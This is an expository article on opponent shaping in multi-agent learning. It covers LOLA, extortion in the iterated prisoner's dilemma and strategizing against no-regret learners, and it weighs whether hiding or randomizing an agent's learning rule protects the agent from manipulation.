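# Hiding or randomizing an agent's learning rule as a defence against opponent shaping

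## What is a learning rule, and how can an opponent exploit it?

Opponent shaping means acting to influence how another agent learns, so that it later behaves in ways that suit you. Any agent that adapts to others is vulnerable to this, because an opponent who can predict how it will adapt can choose moves that influence the adaptation. Opponent shaping is part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies programs that learn by trial and error while interacting with each other. It overlaps with online learning theory, which studies algorithms that make repeated choices and receive a payoff each time.

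Software agents already interact outside the laboratory. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) mentions trading agents that negotiate on market platforms and personal assistants that arrange appointments between people. By the paper's definition, such agents may hold private information, may have competing objectives, and can adapt to what other agents do. Such an agent may eventually meet a counterpart (any other agent it interacts with, hostile or not) that has worked out how the first agent responds to experience.

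One proposed defence is to make the agent's learning hard to predict. A developer can keep the learning rule secret, let the agent privately randomize parts of it, or add noise to each update. Whether these measures help depends on what the shaper, an opponent that plays to steer the agent's learning, needs to know about the agent.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the shaping experiments use the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −2. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. A player always scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round two self-interested players both defect and get −2 each, though both would have preferred the −1 from mutual cooperation.

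Repetition lets the players react to each other. A tit-for-tat player, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players average −1 a round. If a player remembers only the previous round, five numbers fully describe its behaviour: its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. A description of how a player currently behaves is called a policy.

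A learning rule maps an agent's experience to how it will play next. It includes the size of the agent's adjustments, how far back its memory goes, and any random draws it makes. The border between a policy and a learning rule is partly a convention, because tit-for-tat also maps experience to a next move. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) observe in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* that a learning agent is in effect a policy with unlimited memory. The distinction is still useful because a learner's policy can look harmless at every moment while the rule that changes it is easy to exploit.

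The simplest rule in this literature is that of the naive learner, which treats the other players as a fixed part of its environment. Let x stand for the shaper's policy and y for the learner's, and let S(x, y) and L(x, y) be the long-run returns that the shaper and the learner can expect. The naive learner works out which small change in y would raise L if x stayed put, and takes a step that way:

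new y = y + η · ∂L/∂y

Here η is the learner's step size, and the gradient ∂L/∂y is the rate at which L changes as y changes. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners on the repeated dilemma in 50 runs from random starting points. The pairs averaged −1.98 per round, which means both learners defected almost all the time.

### The shaping term

Foerster and colleagues then asked how a player should act if it knows that its opponent updates in this way. Their method goes by the name LOLA, from the title of the paper. A LOLA agent evaluates its return as it will stand after the learner's next update:

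S(x, y + η · ∂L/∂y)

For small steps, a first-order Taylor expansion turns this into

S(x, y) + η · (∂L/∂y) · (∂S/∂y)

The second part is the shaping term, which is the learner's step size times the product of two gradients. One gradient is the direction the learner is about to move, and the other is the direction that would help the shaper. With several parameters, the product is a dot product, which is positive when the two directions broadly agree.

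The shaper controls neither η nor y, but the learner's gradient depends on x, and that is its point of leverage. Differentiating with respect to x gives the shaper its own update: the ordinary gradient ∂S/∂x, plus a correction

η · (∂²L/∂x∂y) · (∂S/∂y)

with both parts multiplied by the shaper's own step size. The mixed derivative in the middle measures how far a change in the shaper's policy turns the learner's direction of learning. A full differentiation yields one more term, because ∂S/∂y also depends on x. Foerster and colleagues left it out, and Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, restored it and made it central to a more stable version of the method.

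A small case can be worked by hand. Suppose the learner cooperates with the same probability q in every round. The shaper cooperates with probability a if the learner has just cooperated, and with probability b if it has just defected. Write r for the difference a − b, the strength of the shaper's reaction. Over many rounds the learner averages

L = −2 + 2b + (2r − 1) · q

so its gradient is 2r − 1. Against a shaper that ignores its moves (r = 0) the gradient is −1 and the learner drifts into defection. Once r passes one half, the gradient turns positive, and the same learner with the same rule drifts into cooperation. The shaper gains 2 − r for each unit rise in q, which makes the shaping term η(2r − 1)(2 − r). It climbs from −2η at r = 0 to +η at r = 1, where the shaper plays tit-for-tat. If the players cannot react to each other at all, r stays at 0 and the shaper has nothing to steer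 with in this game.

The effect was fairly mild in the experiments. A LOLA agent with exact gradients earned −1.28 per round against a naive learner, which earned −1.54. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the pairing and got −1.30 and −1.52. The naive learner did better against the LOLA agent than against another naive learner, where it earned −1.99, but well short of the −1.04 that two LOLA agents earned against each other. On these numbers, a developer who made the learner impossible to shape and changed nothing else would have left it worse off.

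### Extortion

The case for a defence rests more on extortion, which Press and Dyson discovered in the same game and described in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). An extortioner reacts to the learner's moves in a way that makes cooperation the learner's best reply but gives the extortioner most of the gain from it. The learner can always refuse by defecting, but then it gets even less.

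For example, suppose that in the small case above the shaper cooperates with probability 5/7 after the learner has cooperated, and never after it has defected. The learner's gradient is then 3/7, which is positive, so the learner climbs to full cooperation, where it earns about −1.57 a round and the shaper earns about −0.71. Relative to the −2 that each earns under mutual defection, the shaper gains three times as much as the learner. Press and Dyson's formulas give the same figures for these payoffs and an extortion factor of three. The factor fixes the ratio of the two gains whatever the learner does. A greedier shaper can set it higher, but as it grows, the learner's incentive to cooperate shrinks towards zero.

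That strategy does not use the step size η. Press and Dyson remark that a player facing an opponent of this sort can leave the fixed strategy in place, because the opponent raises the player's score by improving its own. They tested the idea numerically with an extortion factor of 5 against ten learners, each of which weighted the parts of its gradient differently and so took a different path. All ten paths ended at the extortioner's maximum score, but Press and Dyson say they have no proof that every such path does.

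They do describe one kind of player that can do better, a player with what they call a theory of mind, which recognises that the extortioner might change its strategy. Such a player can hold out for a fairer split, lowering both players' scores in the hope that the extortioner gives way. If the extortioner's strategy really is fixed, holding out achieves nothing.

### Regret, swap regret and the Stackelberg value

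Gradient learners have few guarantees. Online learning theorists instead start with a guarantee and ask what a shaper can extract from any algorithm that meets it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, set out the three notions the argument needs.

Regret compares the learner's total payoff with that of the best single action in hindsight. If action i would have paid r(i, t) in round t, and the learner actually chose i(t), then

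regret = max over i of Σ [ r(i, t) − r(i(t), t) ]

where the sum runs over all T rounds. An algorithm is no-regret if its expected regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks to zero. A commuter who drove every day for a month, and who would have saved ten hours in total by always taking the train, has a regret of ten hours.

Swap regret compares the learner's results with those of the best rule of the form "whenever I played this, I should have played that", instead of with the single best action. The rule may treat each action differently. Suppose the commuter took the bus throughout January and walked throughout an equally long February. The bus and walking were equally fast in both months, while the train was ten minutes faster each day in January and ten minutes slower each day in February. No single choice for both months would have saved time overall,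 so the regret is zero. But taking the train whenever the commuter took the bus would have saved ten minutes on every January day. With a no-swap-regret algorithm, the average improvement available from such swaps goes to zero over time. The example needs three actions because, as Deng and colleagues show, a no-regret learner with only two actions automatically has no swap regret.

The Stackelberg value is the most a player can get by announcing one fixed mixed strategy (a set of probabilities over its actions) when the other player replies optimally. For example, if a tram company announces that it will check one ride in five and sets the fine above five times the fare, passengers do best to pay the fare. The company's Stackelberg value is its payoff when it announces the rate of checking that gives it the best result.

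The value V is the benchmark for shaping. Deng and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the game, a shaper can earn arbitrarily close to V per round against any no-regret learner. They also prove that it cannot earn more than V per round in the long run against a no-swap-regret learner. Mean-based learners, which almost always play the action with the best total payoff so far, have only the weaker no-regret guarantee, and in some games a shaper can earn more than V against them.

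These definitions take the counterpart's moves as given, so in the prisoner's dilemma every act of cooperation adds exactly one point of regret, because defecting against the same move would have scored one point more. A learner that applies a no-regret algorithm to the two moves must therefore defect in almost all rounds. No shaper can extort it or sustain mutual cooperation with it, and the shaper's Stackelberg value is −2. The naive gradient learner behaves differently because the return it climbs already includes the shaper's reactions, so cooperating can increase that return. Extortion exploits this sensitivity to the shaper's reactions, and tit-for-tat also depends on it. Results about "learners" carry over between the two literatures only if both assume the learner is choosing among the same things.

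### What a learner can hide, and from whom

Hiding the learning rule can mean several things, and a shaper needs some of them far more than others.

A shaper first needs to know the learner's payoffs. LOLA's shaping term contains the gradient of the learner's objective, so a shaper cannot compute the term without knowing those payoffs. The learner can hardly hide them in a game where payoffs are public, but in a negotiation they may be the main thing it can keep secret.

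A learning rule also belongs to a family, such as gradient ascent, no-regret algorithms or imitation of successful players. If a shaper guesses the family wrong, both sides can suffer. LOLA assumes a naive opponent, so when two LOLA agents meet, each acts as if the other will yield, a fault that Letcher and colleagues call arrogance. In Chicken, where each player loses 100 points in a head-on collision, Lu and colleagues recorded an average score of −85.96 for a pair of LOLA agents. If an agent hides its rule's family and the opponent tries to shape it anyway, both could suffer similar losses.

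A family of learning rules has parameters, such as the step size, the length of memory and the discount on future payoffs. In LOLA, the shaper assumes a value for the learner's step size, and Willi, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) point out in *COLA* that this value may differ from the real one. Such an error changes the size of the first-order shaping term but not its sign.

A learner can also hide its current internal state, separately from its learning rule. For a gradient learner, this state is the current value of y. For a mean-based learner, it is little more than the running total of what each action would have earned. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA without access to the other player's state. Their agents instead estimated the other player's policy from its recorded moves, by finding the parameters that made those moves most likely. The test used the Coin Game, in which two players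 on a grid collect red and blue coins and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with full access picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, and agents that had to estimate did so about 60% of the time, while naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately. Hiding the state therefore made LOLA less effective but did not disable it. Both players were LOLA agents moving towards cooperation, so the test is only indirect evidence about a hostile shaper and a victim.

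The last two things a learner can hide are its random seed and its identity. The seed determines the learner's private random draws, and the learner can keep it hidden even when everything else is public. If the learner hides its identity, a shaper can't tell whether this is an agent it has met before, or a copy of one it has practised on. The shaper may then have a perfect model of the learner and not know when to use it.

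The value of each secret depends on the shaper's access to the learner. With the most access, the shaper has the code and can compute the learner's response to any move. LOLA in its exact form assumes this and also reads the learner's current parameters. At the next level, the shaper has resettable access and can play many times against fresh copies of the learner, or of a close substitute. The methods that *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) describes as model-free train this way. Each trial in its experiments consists of 1,000 episodes of 100 choices. The learner updates after every episode, the shaper updates only after the trial, and the next trial starts with a fresh learner. Lu and colleagues introduced this kind of shaper with M-FOS, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a similar scheme with language models on both sides. With the least access, the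 shaper gets one live interaction and no rehearsal.

| What the learner hides | Shaper has the code | Shaper has resettable access | Shaper has one live interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Known if the reward is part of the code | Inferable from what the copies learn to do | A guess from the setting and the learner's drift |
| Family of rule | Known | Unknown, but the shaper can train without it | An assumption, open to costly error |
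| Parameters | Known | Measurable by repeated probing | A rough estimate from a moving target |
| Current internal state | Computable if the shaper saw all the learner's inputs and the rule has no private draws | Known at each reset, then as in a live game | An estimate from recent moves |
| Random seed | Hidden if the learner draws it at run time | Hidden, but the shaper can average over many draws | Hidden, and the shaper meets a single draw |
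| Identity | Hidden, since code does not reveal who is playing | Uncertain whether the copies match the agent met later | Uncertain unless behaviour gives it away |

Secrecy helps most in the cases in the right-hand column, but a developer can't assume their agent will face one of those cases. Anyone who can open a new account with a commercially available agent has something close to resettable access, even if the vendor publishes no code.

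### Unpredictable moves and unpredictable responses

The word "unpredictable" covers two properties of an agent that affect shaping differently. The agent's next move may be hard to predict, and so may the way its policy changes in response to what the shaper does.

The first property is the right protection in a game of pure conflict such as matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. A player who shows heads or tails with equal probability gives the opponent nothing to exploit in the next round. Shaping works on a slower timescale. A learner that cooperates with probability 0.5 is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but that probability may still move to 0.52 after one kind of treatment and to 0.48 after another. The shaper only needs to know which treatment raises the probability, and can learn this without being able to predict the learner's next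 action.

Even that knowledge only needs to be right on average, because a shaper that cannot predict any single update can still keep nearly all of its influence over many updates. In the earlier small case, the shaper plays tit-for-tat, and the learner starts at q = 0.5 with a step size of 0.02. The learner's gradient is 1, so each update adds 0.02, and q reaches 0.9 after twenty updates. If the learner also tosses a private coin at each update to decide whether to add or subtract a further 0.02, each update moves q by either 0 or 0.04, and the shaper cannot predict which. Over twenty updates, the steady part still adds up to 0.4, while the random part typically comes to about 0.09 in either direction, because the independent random changes largely cancel.

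The algebra of the shaping term gives the same answer. The term is linear in the learner's step, so a shaper that wants the best expected result can replace the actual step with the average one. Zero-mean noise drops out, and a random η matters only through its mean, provided the draw does not depend on what the shaper did. This argument is first-order, so when steps are large or the shaper's return curves sharply, the spread of the learner's responses also matters. Lu and colleagues' model of the learner allows its update to be random.

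Press and Dyson prove that if an extortioner keeps to a fixed strategy, any strategy the other player uses, however fast it varies, is equivalent from the extortioner's side to some constant one. Switching strategies therefore cannot change the ratio between the two players' gains. The learner can still cooperate less, but that reduces both players' gains together.

To weaken shaping at its source, a learner has to change its average response. The obvious way is to respond less to its own payoffs, but then it also adapts less to counterparts that aren't trying to exploit it, including those whose reciprocity would have raised its payoff from −2 to −1.

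### A standard for judging secrecy

In 1883, August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. In the modern reading given in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), security must rest only on the choice of key, and everything else, including the algorithm, counts as public knowledge. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". The practical reason, according to Petitcolas, is that every secret is a potential point of failure, so a designer should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily.

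By this standard, some rows of the table make much better secrets than others. The random seed is the most like a key, because a learner can easily draw a new one at any time. The family of the rule is a poor secret because many people in a company will know it, every copy of the agent shares it, and replacing it after a leak may mean training the agent again. Parameters fall somewhere in between, since a developer can change a step size quickly, but only within the range where the agent still learns well.

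Security games provide a working example of defence by randomization. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe models in which a defender first commits to a randomized strategy and an attacker then chooses its best response. One of these models, ARMOR, was deployed at Los Angeles International Airport. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows all the probabilities but not which action will be drawn.

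Unlike an airport patrol, which has to hide its next move, a learner has to hide how it responds to its opponent. A good cipher protects a message even from someone who knows the algorithm, as long as they lack the key. A learner's random seed may protect far less, because a shaper that knows the learning rule can average the learner's responses over all the seeds and plan against that average. A concealment scheme should therefore be judged by how much a shaper could still gain if it knew everything about the learner except the seed. For a no-regret learner, that gain should be compared with the Stackelberg value.

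## Can hiding the learning rule stop an opponent in principle?

If a learner's payoffs are public and it runs a no-regret algorithm, hiding the algorithm gives it almost no protection. Deng and colleagues prove that a shaper can earn close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, and the shaper's strategy in their proof doesn't depend on which algorithm the learner runs. This works because, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains, a no-regret learner converges to a best response against an opponent that never changes its strategy. The shaper can therefore choose one good mixed strategy and keep playing it while the learner converges.

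The only complication is ties. Suppose the shaper plays Up or Down while the learner plays Left or Right. The learner scores 1 for Left against Up or Right against Down, and 0 otherwise. The shaper scores 1 for Down against Left, 0.1 for Down against Right, and 0 for Up. The shaper does best by playing Down as often as possible while the learner still prefers Left. The limit is half the time, so the Stackelberg value is 0.5. But at exactly one half, Left and Right give the learner the same expected score, so it may choose Right.

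The shaper can break the tie by playing Up 51% of the time. Left now gives the learner an average of 0.51 and Right gives 0.49, so the learner's regret grows by 0.02 each time it plays Right. If its algorithm keeps regret below 1,000 over a million rounds, the learner can play Right in at most 50,000 of them. In the other rounds the shaper averages 0.49. Deng and colleagues use the same approach in their proof for any game where the learner has no weakly dominated action (one that some mix of its other actions always equals or beats), and the learner's choice of algorithm affects only how long the shaper waits.

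### A learner that hides its payoffs

The shaper needed the learner's payoffs to find the 51% strategy. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) considers a shaper that doesn't know them. This shaper knows its own payoffs, sees how the learner plays, and knows that the learner is no-regret. The paper proves that this information is not enough, even when the learner's payoffs can take only two forms.

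One form is the matching game just described. In the other, here called the dominance game, Right gives the learner a higher payoff than Left whatever the shaper does. The table uses 0.1 where Zhang and colleagues allow any value between 0 and 0.5.

| Shaper's move, learner's move | Shaper's payoff in both games | Learner's payoff, dominance game | Learner's payoff, matching game |
|---|---|---|---|
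| Up, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Up, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Down, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Down, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In the dominance game, the learner always plays Right, so the shaper's best strategy is to play Down every round and collect 0.1, its Stackelberg value. If the shaper's algorithm succeeds here, meaning that its average shortfall from 0.1 shrinks to zero over time, it must play Down in nearly every round.

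Suppose the learner also plays Right every round in the matching game. The shaper sees the same moves as before, so its algorithm again plays Down in nearly every round. It earns about 0.1 a round when it could have earned nearly 0.5. The learner has no regret, because Right is the best reply to Down. It earns about 1 a round, compared with about 0.5 if the shaper had known its payoffs.

However, this learner is not yet no-regret. If a different shaper always played Up in the matching game, a learner stuck on Right would lose a point every round. Zhang and colleagues fix this by having the learner keep a running total of how far the shaper has fallen short of 0.1 a round. This total grows whenever the shaper plays Up. If it passes a threshold, the learner switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm.

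Let g(T) bound the shaper's expected total shortfall in the dominance game over T rounds. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at √(T · g(T)), which is much larger than g(T), so the shortfall of the shaper they started with almost never exceeds it. The threshold is also much smaller than T, which keeps the learner's regret before switching to a vanishing share of T as well, so the learner is no-regret against everyone.

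*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) extends the same idea to a shaper that has received correct advice and a learner that meets the stronger no-swap-regret standard. The learner acts as if it had quite different payoffs and punishes the shaper for playing the strategies that should have worked, until the shaper abandons them. The rest of the time, the learner follows an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm, which preserves its guarantee.

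### How far the impossibility result reaches

Zhang and colleagues fix the shaper's algorithm first and then build a learner to defeat it. The trigger depends on g(T), a property of that shaper which a real learner would have no obvious way to know. They allow this because they only set out to prove that such a learner exists. A developer has to choose one learning rule before knowing which shapers it will face.

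No single no-regret rule can defeat every shaper. Whatever algorithm a learner with the matching-game payoffs uses, some shaper will play Up 51% of the time from the start, perhaps through a lucky guess, and earn about 0.49. A more practical aim is to do well on average against a range of shapers. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a learning algorithm that Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider designed for this purpose, given a probability distribution over the types of shaper it will meet.

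The theorem is also at least as much about hidden payoffs as about a hidden learning rule. Zhang and colleagues point out that a shaper that knew the true payoffs could steer the learner in either of their games, so the shaper's difficulty is finding out the payoffs. The result therefore doesn't support hiding an agent's algorithm as a defence when everyone can guess its payoffs.

The result is also limited because its proof assumes that the shaper's average shortfall in the dominance game goes to zero. A shaper that can accept a small permanent loss could spend the first hundredth of the rounds playing Up 51% of the time and watching the reply. In the matching game, a learner that always played Right during this test would build up regret of 0.0002T. It could not count on reducing that regret later, because the shaper might play Up and Down equally often from then on. A no-regret learner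 must therefore play Left in nearly all of the test rounds once T is large enough, whereas in the dominance game it must play Right.

The shaper now knows which game it is in. In the matching game it carries on and earns about 0.49. In the dominance game it switches to Down, and the test has lowered its average payoff by about 0.0005 a round. Against this pair of games, a shaper can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value if the interaction lasts long enough, although Zhang and colleagues describe their theorem as ruling out even an approximate Stackelberg value. The theorem does rule out a shortfall that vanishes in both games.

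### Exploring first, then committing

Zhang and colleagues also found that, to regain its advantage, a shaper needs to learn only which of its mixed strategies lead to which best reply. It does not need the learner's exact payoffs, because doubling them all, or adding a bonus that depends only on the shaper's move, leaves the learner's preferences between its own actions unchanged. In the matching game, the learner's best reply is Left when the shaper plays Up with probability above one half, and Right when that probability is below one half. In the dominance game, the best reply is always Right.

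The shaper's best strategy usually lies on a border between regions, where an error in the map could lead the learner to choose a reply the shaper doesn't want. The shaper therefore picks a strategy farther from the border than the map's likely error, as it did in moving from 50% to 51%. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the shaper can draw a good enough map in a share of the rounds that shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, it can then commit to one strategy and earn the Stackelberg value in the long run. If the learner's regret after T rounds is at most f(T), the shaper's total shortfall is of the order of √(T · f(T)), plus what it loses while drawing the map and through any errors left in it.

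They also show that the √(T · f(T)) part is essentially the best possible. Many standard algorithms have regret of about √T, which makes this part about T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, the average shortfall after 100 million rounds is then 0.01 per round.

The shaper can draw the map more easily if it knows something about the rule. In one of two examples that Zhang and colleagues give, each player has two actions, and the learner always shifts towards whichever action would have paid more against the shaper's last strategy. The direction of each shift shows which side of the border that strategy was on, the border being where both actions pay the learner equally. The shaper can therefore find the border by repeated halving, and ten halvings narrow it down to about a thousandth of the original range. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a similar method works when the learner has more than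 two actions.

In the other example, the learner uses stochastic mirror ascent, a family of gradient-like algorithms, and the shaper knows the learner's step sizes and the formula that keeps each update close to the current policy. The shaper plays each of its actions many times and infers the learner's payoffs from its updates. The model includes random noise, which Zhang and colleagues say the learner may add on purpose to stop information leaking, but the shaper can average it out. Their bound implies an extra loss for the shaper of about T^(2/3) if it chooses the amount of exploration well, which is less than the T^(3/4) it already loses against a learner with √T regret.

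These examples are the best theoretical argument for hiding the rule. A shaper that knows the rule can use each update as evidence about the learner's payoffs. If it can't interpret the updates or estimate the rule from play, it has to rely on slower tests, such as the 51% test.

This exploration assumes that the learner's payoffs stay the same. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) studied a leader whose follower has new payoffs in every round, drawn from a distribution the leader does not know. The follower always gives its best reply and does not try to deceive the leader. They prove that a leader who sees only these replies cannot in general bring its average regret to zero, measured against the best fixed commitment. If the leader also learns the follower's payoffs after each round, it can limit the growth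 of its total regret to about √T, where T is the number of rounds. The uncertainty about payoffs protects the follower without a secret learning rule, but few agents could let their real interests vary from round to round.

A counterpart that can pay the learner has another way to steer it. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, consider a mediator that does not know the agents' payoffs but can send them recommendations and attach payments to their actions. The mediator learns from the agents' responses how much they prefer one action to another, then steers them towards its preferred equilibrium. Its average payment shrinks to zero over time. The method relies on each agent keeping a separate learning state for every context the mediator presents. Because a new context starts a fresh state, the mediator has something close to resettable access.

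### How long it takes to read a learner

A shaper may eventually be able to map a learner's preferences, but too slowly for this to be useful. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) found in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* that the time needed depends heavily on the learner's algorithm. If no best-response region is so small that the shaper could hardly find it, the shaper can find a nearly optimal strategy against any learner whose no-regret guarantee holds at every stage of the game. However, the number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of strategies the shaper has to test, because it may have to play each one until that strategy makes up most of the learner's history.

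Some learners forget earlier play faster. Online gradient descent, for example, has low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole game, so it must respond well to recent play. Against such a learner, the shaper needs only polynomially many rounds.

Brown and colleagues also constructed a family of games that separates no-swap-regret learners from a mean-based one. The shaper has M actions. For each action, the learner has two candidate replies, one that gives the shaper a positive payoff and one that gives it zero. Only the learner knows which reply it prefers, and the preferred reply gives it a payoff of 1. The learner also has safety actions, each of which gives it 2/3 against either of two particular shaper actions.

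Suppose the shaper has played action A 100 times and now wants to see the learner's reply to action B. After n rounds of B, the safety action covering A and B would have earned a total of 2/3 × (100 + n), while the preferred reply to B would have earned n. A mean-based learner chooses by these totals, so it doesn't reveal its reply to B until n reaches 200. Testing a further action C then takes 400 rounds, and the number doubles with each new action. Brown and colleagues' proof, which allows for smaller effects, guarantees growth by a factor of at least 1.5 per action, or more than 600 million over 50 actions.

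A no-swap-regret learner cannot keep playing the safety action for that long. While the shaper plays B, each round of the safety action adds 1/3 to the learner's swap regret for not having played the preferred reply, and earlier rounds can offset only a limited amount of this regret. The learner must soon switch, which reveals its preference. The shaper can find its best strategy in a number of rounds that grows with M³ times the learner's regret bound.

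The learner with the stronger guarantee is therefore easier for a shaper to figure out. A no-swap-regret learner limits the shaper to the Stackelberg value but lets the shaper reach it quickly. The mean-based learner in this construction can delay the shaper for a very long time, although in other games a shaper that knows a mean-based learner's payoffs can get more than the Stackelberg value. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* reports a similar delay for fictitious play, in which the learner always plays the best reply to its opponent's record so far. If the shaper doesn't know the learner's payoffs, the number of rounds it needs can grow exponentially with the accuracy it wants.

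The order of choices in Brown and colleagues' result suits a developer better than the order in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, because one fixed algorithm delays every possible shaper strategy. The developer could publish that algorithm, since the secret lies in the payoffs. This is an improvement by Kerckhoffs's standard, but payoffs make an awkward key because an agent cannot replace them whenever they leak. The delay also depends on having many actions to test, so there is almost no delay in a game with two moves on each side.

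### When both sides plan ahead

So far only the shaper has chosen its algorithm with the other player's in mind. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when both players choose their algorithms strategically. It looks for equilibria, which are pairs of algorithms from which neither player gains by switching. One player knows exactly which game they are playing, while the other has only a signal about the game that may be wrong.

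The informed player can always get its Stackelberg value in some equilibrium, but in some games the less informed player cannot get its Stackelberg value in any equilibrium, however long the game lasts, unless its signal is perfectly reliable. The proof uses two games in which the less informed player has identical payoffs, so it cannot tell from its payoffs which game it is playing. It would want to play differently in each, but the informed player prefers the outcome of one game and can gain by always acting as if they were playing that one.

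In other games the less informed player discovers the truth but still cannot use it, because if it did, the informed player would have done better with an algorithm that revealed less. This barrier disappears when the information comes from outside the interaction. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that a player can reach its Stackelberg value if it has an independent source of information that grows more accurate over time. A learner that is careful about what its moves reveal would therefore gain little if a shaper could find out its payoffs elsewhere.

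The player who knows the game has the advantage, and that player may well be the shaper. In the equilibrium that gives the informed player its Stackelberg value, it acts as the shaper by repeating its best fixed strategy while the uninformed player runs a no-swap-regret algorithm. If neither player knows the game fully, the one with the worse signal can do better. In one of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' examples, that player identifies the game from its own payoff after one round, while the other player learns nothing from its payoffs because they are the same in both possible games.

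## Can an opponent work out the hidden rule by watching the agent play?

A shaper that does not know the learning rule can try to infer it from the learner's moves. Its success depends on identifiability, meaning whether an observer could tell different rules apart by the play they produce. Rules that produce identical moves in one kind of play may produce quite different moves in another, and the shaper can often choose which kind of play occurs.

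### Two learners that look the same after one reward

Consider a learner that chooses again and again between Left and Right. It keeps an estimated value for each action, starting at zero, and after each choice it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward − old estimate)

It then chooses Left with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−sensitivity × (estimate for Left − estimate for Right)))

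A learner with zero sensitivity ignores its estimates and chooses at random, while one with very high sensitivity nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate.

Suppose one learner has a step size of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 10, and another has a step size of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 2. Each receives a reward of 1 for choosing Left. Their estimates for Left rise to 0.1 and 0.5. Multiplying each estimate by the learner's sensitivity gives 1, so both learners now choose Left 73% of the time. The table shows what happens if Left keeps giving a reward of 1 and Right gives none.

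| Rewards received for Left | Chance of choosing Left (step size 0.1, sensitivity 10) | Chance of choosing Left (step size 0.5, sensitivity 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 87% | 82% |
| 5 | 98% | 87% |
| 20 | 99.98% | 88% |

Both learners respond identically to the first reward, because that response depends only on the product of step size and sensitivity, which is the same for both. After many rewards, their behaviour depends only on the sensitivity, because neither estimate can rise above 1.

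An observer cannot tell these two rules apart by watching learners that have had only one reward, however many it watches. After two rewards, the rules' probabilities for the next choice differ by about five percentage points. The observer would need to watch roughly 450 fresh learners make that choice to reach odds of 100 to 1 for one rule over the other.

A shaper that controls the rewards can do much better. It rewards the learner 20 times for choosing Left, then keeps doing so while watching for any choice of Right. By then, the learner with the larger step size still tries Right in about 12% of rounds, while the other does so less than once in 6,000 rounds. If the shaper is facing the learner with the larger step size, it has a 99% chance of seeing Right at least once in the next 36 rounds. The whole test takes about 60 rounds.

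The shaper may not need to run it, though. If the shaper plans to reward the learner only once, the two rules are the same for its purposes.

### How long a learner can keep surprising an observer

An observer with a list of candidate rules can bound how often the learner will surprise it. Suppose the true rule is one of N candidates, all equally likely at first, and the observer updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule after every move. It forecasts each move by averaging the candidates' move probabilities, giving more weight to candidates that have predicted well so far.

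Let p(moves) be the probability that the true rule gives to the whole sequence of the learner's moves, and let m(moves) be the probability that the observer's successive forecasts give to it. Bayesian updating makes m(moves) equal to the plain average of the N candidates' probabilities for that sequence. Since the true rule is one of the N,

m(moves) ≥ p(moves) / N

and therefore

log [ p(moves) / m(moves) ] ≤ log N

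The expected value of the left-hand side is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the forecast, summed over rounds. Relative entropy is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the forecast probability, and it is zero only if the forecast is exactly right. By this measure, the observer's total expected error is at most log N, however long the game lasts.

For example, a grid of 32 possible step sizes and 32 possible sensitivities contains 1,024 rules. The total relative entropy of the observer's forecasts is then at most 10 bits, or 6.93 in natural logarithms. By Pinsker's inequality, a forecast that gets an event's probability wrong by d adds at least 2d² to the 6.93 total. An error of 0.1 or more therefore adds at least 0.02, so on average the observer can make such errors in at most about 350 rounds. Doubling the number of candidate rules raises this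 limit by only about 35 rounds.

The calculation still holds if the shaper chooses its moves based on what it has seen, because its choice depends on the past and not on which candidate is true. If some candidates are likelier than others at the start, log N becomes the logarithm of one over the true rule's starting probability. If the true rule is missing from the list, its starting probability is zero and the calculation gives no limit. The observer can guard against this by making the list longer, which requires few extra rounds but much more computing.

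*Learning to Impersonate* (Naor and Rothblum, 2006) proved a bound of this kind for a problem in cryptography. Alice and Bob share a secret key that helps Alice recognise impostors. Eve, who knows the algorithm Bob runs but not the key, watches his messages and tries to predict the next one well enough to pass as him. If she has unlimited computing power, her forecasts are within ε of the right probabilities in all but about log(number of keys) / (ε²δ²) rounds, where δ is the risk of failure she accepts. The proof relies on the idea that whenever Eve cannot predict Bob's next message, seeing it should teach her something about the key.

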